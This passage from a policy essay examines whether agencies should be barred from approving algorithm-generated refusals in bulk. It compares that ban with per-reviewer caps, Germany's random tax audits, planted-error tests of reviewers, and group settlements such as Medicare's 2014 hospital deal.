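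In Germany, if a tax office's program finds nothing suspicious in an income tax return, the office can issue the assessment without any official having seen the return. This does not seem to wrong a taxpayer whose own figures the program accepted. The duty to examine is much stronger when the agency is about to contradict what a person has said about herself, as the Australian government and HMRC did. So the first premise is convincing for adverse decisions on disputed facts, but weak for decisions that give people what they asked for.

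A list may rest on earlier work, even though signing it seems to involve no examination. Under *Morgan*, subordinates may sift the evidence, and a program compares each person's records separately. But the program uses only the data it receives, and it will not detect that a tax record belongs to the tenant's father unless someone has programmed it to check. Earlier work by staff better answers the concern that nobody examined the case, provided the staff could have changed the outcome. A ban should therefore depend on whether anyone examined the case at any stage, and leave the agency free to decide who signs.

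Existing law shows how hard it is to enforce a softer duty. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Seven of them require "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely. A record of the decision may not help either. Judge Daugherty in Huntington wrote that he had "considered all of the evidence" in decisions for which a lawyer was paying him.

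A ban has much the same weakness, since an official can open 1,000 files without reading any of them. But it works better than a duty of adequate review in extreme cases. Under that duty, ICE could argue that fifteen minutes was adequate for 735 names because its staff had already sorted them. A ban would require ICE to say who had examined each student's file and show that this person could have spared the student. If an official spends ten minutes on each file, however, a court has to judge the quality of the review under either rule.

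The argument about volume is strongest against agencies that start their own cases. Nobody required ICE to search 1.3 million names at once, or HMRC to go from 85 enquiries a week to 5,240. But when an agency opens fewer cases, some people keep money they are not entitled to, and similar people are treated differently depending on whether the agency has reached their files. The German Fiscal Code, as translated in LawEuro's *I. General. 3rd Subchapter. Taxation principles, evidence* (2021), requires tax offices to assess taxes "in a uniform manner" and make sure nobody pays too little.

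But treating cases uniformly does not justify raising unproven debts, and an agency can also balance its work by hiring. The German law professor Heinzten argues that the constitution forbids the state from cutting tax staff so far that they can no longer do their job. If courts accepted that argument more widely, an agency could not plead overload when the government had caused it by cutting posts.

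### Volume that agencies create and volume that arrives

An agency that receives applications, objections or complaints has less control over its caseload, and AI now makes long documents cheap to write. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on overloaded reviewers, collects recent evidence from fields that anyone can submit work to:

- In a set of more than two million preprints (papers posted before peer review), authors who adopted language models raised their output by between 23.7 and 89.3 per cent, depending on their field and background.
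- In 2025, the computer science section of arXiv, a large preprint server, stopped accepting review and position papers that had not passed peer review. In 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month.
- An estimated 21 per cent of the peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, were fully AI-generated.
- The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November.

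The Japanese figure is the closest example to administration, but it covers a single month. Its link to AI drafting comes from the trade press. The other examples concern academic publishing. They make a similar rise in benefit claims and complaints plausible, but they don't show that one has happened.

Naito treats a reviewer's workload as the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one needs. If the workload grows by a steady percentage each year while the office adds the same number of staff each year, the work eventually exceeds the staff's capacity, however large the office was at the start. Hiring delays that moment less than one might expect. If the ten reviewers can examine 120 cases a day but receive 100, and the workload grows by 30 per cent a year, they fall behind after about eight months. Twice as many reviewers would fall behind after about three years and four months.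 Halving the growth rate to 15 per cent would roughly double either period.

Naito proposes capping the workload that enters review. Software would estimate the burden of each submission from features it can count, such as the number of pages and claims in a patent application, and submissions above the cap would wait. In the paper's simulation, this postpones overload by a median of three years compared with adding capacity alone. But the parameters are assumptions, and in most runs the advantage disappears if the effect fades within about six years.

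Such a cap suits preprints better than benefits. A researcher can wait a month to post a paper, but a tenant who cannot pay her rent may lose her home. Unlike a preprint server, a housing office also serves a limited number of people, each of whom needs only one allowance. Its workload is more likely to grow through longer files, if tenants who once wrote a paragraph begin to send ten pages with legal citations.

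The agency partly controls how many objections and appeals it receives, since they follow its own decisions. Cigna expected 5 per cent of patients to appeal against a PxDx refusal. If letter-writing software raised that share to 50 per cent, two months of refusals would bring 150,000 appeals instead of 15,000. Batch refusals save money only if few people contest them, so easier appeals could weaken the incentive for batch clearance without a ban.

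A ban on batch clearance mostly slows down an agency that selects its own cases. But when people bring the cases, a ban without more staff creates a queue, and the delay harms the people waiting in it.

### The case against a ban

The most immediate harm of a ban would be delay. If 1,000 applicants with sound claims each wait 100 extra days while officials read everybody's file, together they wait about 274 extra years. An asylum seeker may lack the right to work during that time. The Home Office spared thousands of people such a wait by granting their claims without a full interview.

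This is a good argument for approving applications faster, but it does little to justify batch refusals. A family that already receives child benefit gains from a slower decision to stop it. Reading refusals does take officials' time away from approvals, and an agency may be unable to tell which applications are sound without reading them. Even so, the agency can approve the clear cases first and let the doubtful ones wait.

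A second argument is that general rules can be more accurate than individual judgment and can treat people more equally. Jerry Mashaw, a law professor who studied American disability benefits, argued in *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983) that an agency can be just without resembling a court if it applies its standards accurately and consistently at a reasonable cost. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that officials who think they are judging an individual are also generalising, for instance from how a claimant behaves or what a doctor's letter usually means.

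Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, apply this reasoning to AI. Officials get tired, forget things, look for evidence that confirms what they already believe and treat people differently by race and sex. The results of disability claims in the United States differ markedly between officials. A single program used nationwide could treat like cases alike, and an agency could correct it more easily than retrain thousands of people. They cite estimates that an algorithm for bail decisions could reduce jailing by up to 42 per cent with no increase in crime, and that an algorithm could help water inspectors find up to 600 per cent more violators.

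Both estimates concern predictions, such as which defendant will commit another crime. People are often poor at these, and a program with thousands of past cases has an advantage. Deciding whether a tax record belongs to the right person is different, because the answer is already in a file that someone could open. Uniformity also helps only if the rule is sound. Robodebt applied the same income averaging to everyone and billed people who had reported their income correctly. Coglianese and Lai tell agencies to ask whether automation would do each task better than staff do now, and they do not defend systems like Robodebt.

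People also need to know a general rule in order to contest it. *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* explains that German tax offices keep the details of their risk filters secret. Lutter and Kreth (2015), writing for German judges' associations before the law on these filters passed, objected that secret instructions for groups of cases would abandon individual examination and shift too much power from the legislature to the executive. The details are secret because taxpayers who knew what triggered a check could avoid it, but that reason hardly applies to a rule for calculating a rent allowance.

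But Coglianese and Lai's reasoning supports an openly automated decision, validated in advance, more than it supports batch clearance. An official who clicks "approve all" does not improve the program's rule, whether or not that rule is accurate and fair.

Green argues against a ban from the opposite direction, saying that human review gives false comfort. Most of the studies he reviewed found that people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London judged three times as many of a facial recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often overrode risk scores that favoured release, and their overrides were harsher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. Explanations of the algorithm's output did not reliably help and sometimes made people trust wrong advice more. Legislators who trust human review may therefore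 allow a flawed system they would otherwise have rejected.

The comfort also affects who gets blamed. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green considers the people who chose to use the system more responsible than the detective who relied on it.

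In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, as long as it did not determine the sentence. Coglianese and Lai cite the ruling as an example of how a human in the process eases concerns about accountability. Green finds the court's reasoning circular because there is no point in using the score if it may not change any sentence, and if it may, the judge's discretion does not remove the danger.

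Green makes the stronger case in this exchange, but his evidence has limits as an argument against a ban. It mostly concerns predictions, and he is right that judging a machine's forecast can be harder than making one's own. The Los Angeles experiment on default judgments, published after his survey, tested factual checks against a file, and there the reviewers caught most of the software's mistakes. Someone who opens the tenant's application can catch an error without being better than the program at forecasting, for example by noticing that the tax record shows a different date of birth.

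Green's point about blame does apply to a ban. If the law punished only the official who signed the list, the managers who gave her 1,000 cases and twenty minutes could blame her. A ban should bind whoever sets the number of cases. Green's proposal also starts with the leadership. Before using an algorithm in important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that any human review works, and win approval after public scrutiny.

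Finally, agencies might comply with a ban in ways that help nobody. At one second per click, the housing official could approve 1,000 refusals separately in about 17 minutes, slightly less time than she spent on the list. Green notes that laws against solely automated decisions already give agencies a reason to add a person who merely approves the output. A ban on empty approval would give them a reason to remove that person and automate the decision completely, wherever the law allows it.

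Full automation would at least be more honest, and in Britain the agency would have to tell people about it. But it would also remove the last person who might notice a problem with the list. A legislature could stop agencies from automating to avoid the prohibition by applying the duty to examine to adverse decisions on disputed facts, whether an official or a program makes them. Germany could still accept tax returns automatically under that rule. Stopping officials from opening files without reading them is harder, because it requires evidence that they read what they opened.

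### Banning only adverse batches

A narrower law would let agencies grant applications in batches but require them to examine each case before refusing or taking anything away. This answers the objection about delay. Suppose a program proposes to grant 800 of 1,000 applications and refuse 200. At 30 minutes each, examining all of them takes 500 hours, and examining only the proposed refusals takes 100. Ten reviewers reading six hours a day would finish in under two days instead of more than eight.

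The rule also fits the first premise, because people rarely need protection from a decision that grants their request. Some do, such as the Kentucky clients whose bulk approvals left them with files too thin to defend later. A grant can also be adverse to someone else if the fund is limited or the licence is exclusive.

An agency could evade the rule by avoiding the word "refusal", for instance by treating claims as withdrawn, as the Home Office did. It could also grant less than the applicant asked for, or suspend a payment "pending enquiries" and never finish them. The law would therefore have to define an adverse decision by its effect on the person, and treat an applicant's silence as a reason to examine the file, not to close it.

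### Capping cases per reviewer

A daily cap on the number of cases each person may sign off directly limits volume. It also gives reviewers less reason to sign off cases without examining them, because a reviewer limited to twelve cases gains little by rushing. At 30 minutes each, twelve cases take six hours, and the ten reviewers would need just over eight working days for the 1,000 refusals. An inspector could enforce the cap using a log of names and dates.

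The number of cases is a crude measure of workload. Naito points out that a patent application with three claims and ten pages takes far less work than one with fifty claims and 120 pages. A flat cap on cases would leave some reviewers idle and others hurried. Weighting cases by length would be fairer, though an agency could then claim its cases are simpler than they are.

The easiest way to evade a daily cap on cases per reviewer is to divide the list among more reviewers. An agency could appoint temporary staff with no experience, as HMRC did, and give each of them twelve cases a day that they do not know how to judge. It could also treat the cap as a target. A cap also doesn't show whether reviewers used the time it gave them. Judge Daugherty's average of about 87 minutes per case would satisfy most caps.

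### Random checks in German income tax

Section 88(5) of the German Fiscal Code combines automation with a duty to examine some cases at random. A filter searches each income tax return for risks, such as a figure very different from last year's. If it finds none, the office can issue the assessment automatically. If it finds one, an official receives a note about it and generally deals only with that point. The system must also pick enough returns at random for officials to examine in full, whatever the filter found.

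Examining random cases answers the objection that nobody knows whether the program or the official is more accurate. It can reveal errors the filter misses, and the federal and state governments use the results to improve the filter's rules. Most German states examine 2 per cent of returns this way. Rhineland-Palatinate examined 3 per cent until it lowered its quota to 2 per cent, starting with the 2018 tax year. It handles more than 1.3 million assessments a year, so the change reduced the number of random cases from about 39,000 to about 26,000.

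That state's public auditors tested whether officials really examined these cases, and published the results in Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020). They reworked 488 randomly selected assessments and found defects in 293 (60 per cent). The tax offices had checked these cases no more thoroughly than ordinary flagged ones. The offices had made enquiries in only one case in five and skipped simple checks, such as verifying the distance between a taxpayer's home and workplace, even when the figures looked doubtful.

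The auditors also counted cases in which an official had failed to clarify the facts, so the 60 per cent does not mean that six in ten taxpayers paid the wrong amount. The net loss of tax was just over €175,000, or about €360 for each of the 488 assessments. The damage to the evidence was more serious, because governments were adjusting a nationwide filter partly based on checks that officials had not carried out properly.

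This is a warning for any law that relies on careful review, because the offices did not comply even though the duty to examine was explicit and the number of cases was small. The Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz blamed the lack of detailed instructions and recommended that supervisors co-sign these cases. The tax administration replied that most of the audited cases predated its new training, and that officials had since begun to correct more returns.

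Bavaria's audit office, the ORH, found similar faults. According to its *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), the state's finance ministry chose training and meetings over special quality teams, saying there was no evidence from other states that such teams helped. The ORH pointed out that only one state, North Rhine-Westphalia, had them, so there was nothing to compare. In June 2025 the ORH accepted that the ministry had largely met its concerns, but it gave no new error rate, so it is unclear whether officials now examine the random cases better.

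Engstrom and Ho propose a stricter version, in which an agency reserves a random set of cases for officials to decide by hand and compares the results with the program's. The officials should decide before they see the program's answer, so that the comparison is informative. Green cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm when they had to form a view first.

An agency could still evade the rule by assigning its best staff to the random cases, or by changing the measure when the results are disappointing. Engstrom and Ho describe how Sunnyvale, California, once a model of performance measurement in government, changed the weights in its performance index when the index fell. Even without such evasion, a random check does little for the people outside the sample. A 2 per cent check of the housing office's 1,000 refusals would cover 20 tenants and find, on average, fewer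 than one of the 30 false flags.

### Planted errors

An agency can test whether reviewers read their files by planting cases with known mistakes and counting how many they catch. This is the most direct way to tell a real review from an empty one, since both leave the same record. An official who approves all 20 wrong refusals planted in a list of 1,000 has almost certainly not examined the other files. The agency would have to stop the planted decisions before any letter went out.

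A good score is harder to interpret, because planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI that writes and tests software, suggests a way to measure the difference. The measure is the share of the system's own errors that a reviewer misses, divided by the share of independently planted errors that she misses. A result of 1 means she catches both equally well. A higher number means she tends to overlook the same things as the system.

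Suppose the housing official misses 5 of 20 planted errors (25 per cent), and an outside audit finds that she passed 24 of the 30 real false flags (80 per cent). The ratio of the second rate to the first is 3.2, so the planted errors greatly overstate her accuracy. Perhaps they were obvious, such as an income with an extra zero, while the real mistakes came from plausible records about the wrong person.

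Someone must find the real errors before the ratio can be calculated, so planted cases work best alongside a random sample that outsiders have read. Ghanem reports a contest in which automated systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws, plus 18 real ones that nobody had known about. The organisers could calculate what share of the planted flaws the systems had missed, but not what share of the real ones. The ratio is a proposal for testing software, so applying it to benefit decisions is an extrapolation.

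A manager who wants good scores can plant easy errors or tell staff which week the test will run, so an outside body would have to design the cases and choose the dates. Planted errors also don't measure whether a reviewer who sees a mistake has the power to correct it.

### Group decisions and the Medicare hospital settlement

When many cases depend on the same question, an agency can answer it once. In Recommendation 2016-2, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, encouraged agencies to consider hearing similar claims together if there are enough of them, a joint proceeding would be manageable, and someone would adequately represent the claimants' interests. It also suggested safeguards, including hearings on whether a proposed outcome is fair and, where appropriate, a right to opt out.

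This answers both the objection about delay and the argument for uniform rules. It would have worked for the question of the pre-filled forms in the Kentucky disability cases, for example. An agency could evade the limits by describing an individual fact as a common one. The Social Security Administration did something close to this when it treated every report from four doctors as tainted. People therefore need a right to dispute whether they belong to the group as much as they need a right to be heard on the common question.

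A settlement that the Medicare agency offered in August 2014 went further, ending disputes without resolving any of the questions they raised. Contractors who earned a share of whatever they recovered had refused payment for many hospital stays because, they said, the patients could have been treated as outpatients. Hospitals appealed, and the appeals overwhelmed a system that was legally required to provide a judge's decision within 90 days. The agency offered to pay a hospital 68 per cent of the value of its disputed claims if it withdrew its appeals. The hospital had to settle all its eligible claims or none.

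By mid-2015 more than 1,900 hospitals had accepted, settling about 300,000 claims for about $1.3 billion, or roughly 160 claims per hospital and $4,300 per claim. Nobody had established which of the stays were justified, so a hospital received the same 68 per cent whether it was certain to win a claim or certain to lose it.

A settlement at 68 per cent may be fair to a hospital with 160 claims. If the hospital expected to win about two thirds of its appeals, the settlement paid roughly what the appeals would have, only sooner. Hospitals also had lawyers and could refuse. A tenant has only one claim, so she can't make up a loss on it by winning others. If she is entitled to her allowance, 68 per cent of it leaves her short of the rent, and she may accept only because she needs the money now.

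The settlement cleared a backlog that Medicare's own contractors had helped to create, and the long wait made the offer more attractive. An agency that could count on such a settlement would have less reason to limit its refusals. A legislature that allows bulk settlements could counter this effect by requiring the agency to review a random sample of the settled cases, publish how many of the refusals were wrong, and pay claimants in full if it missed the legal deadline.
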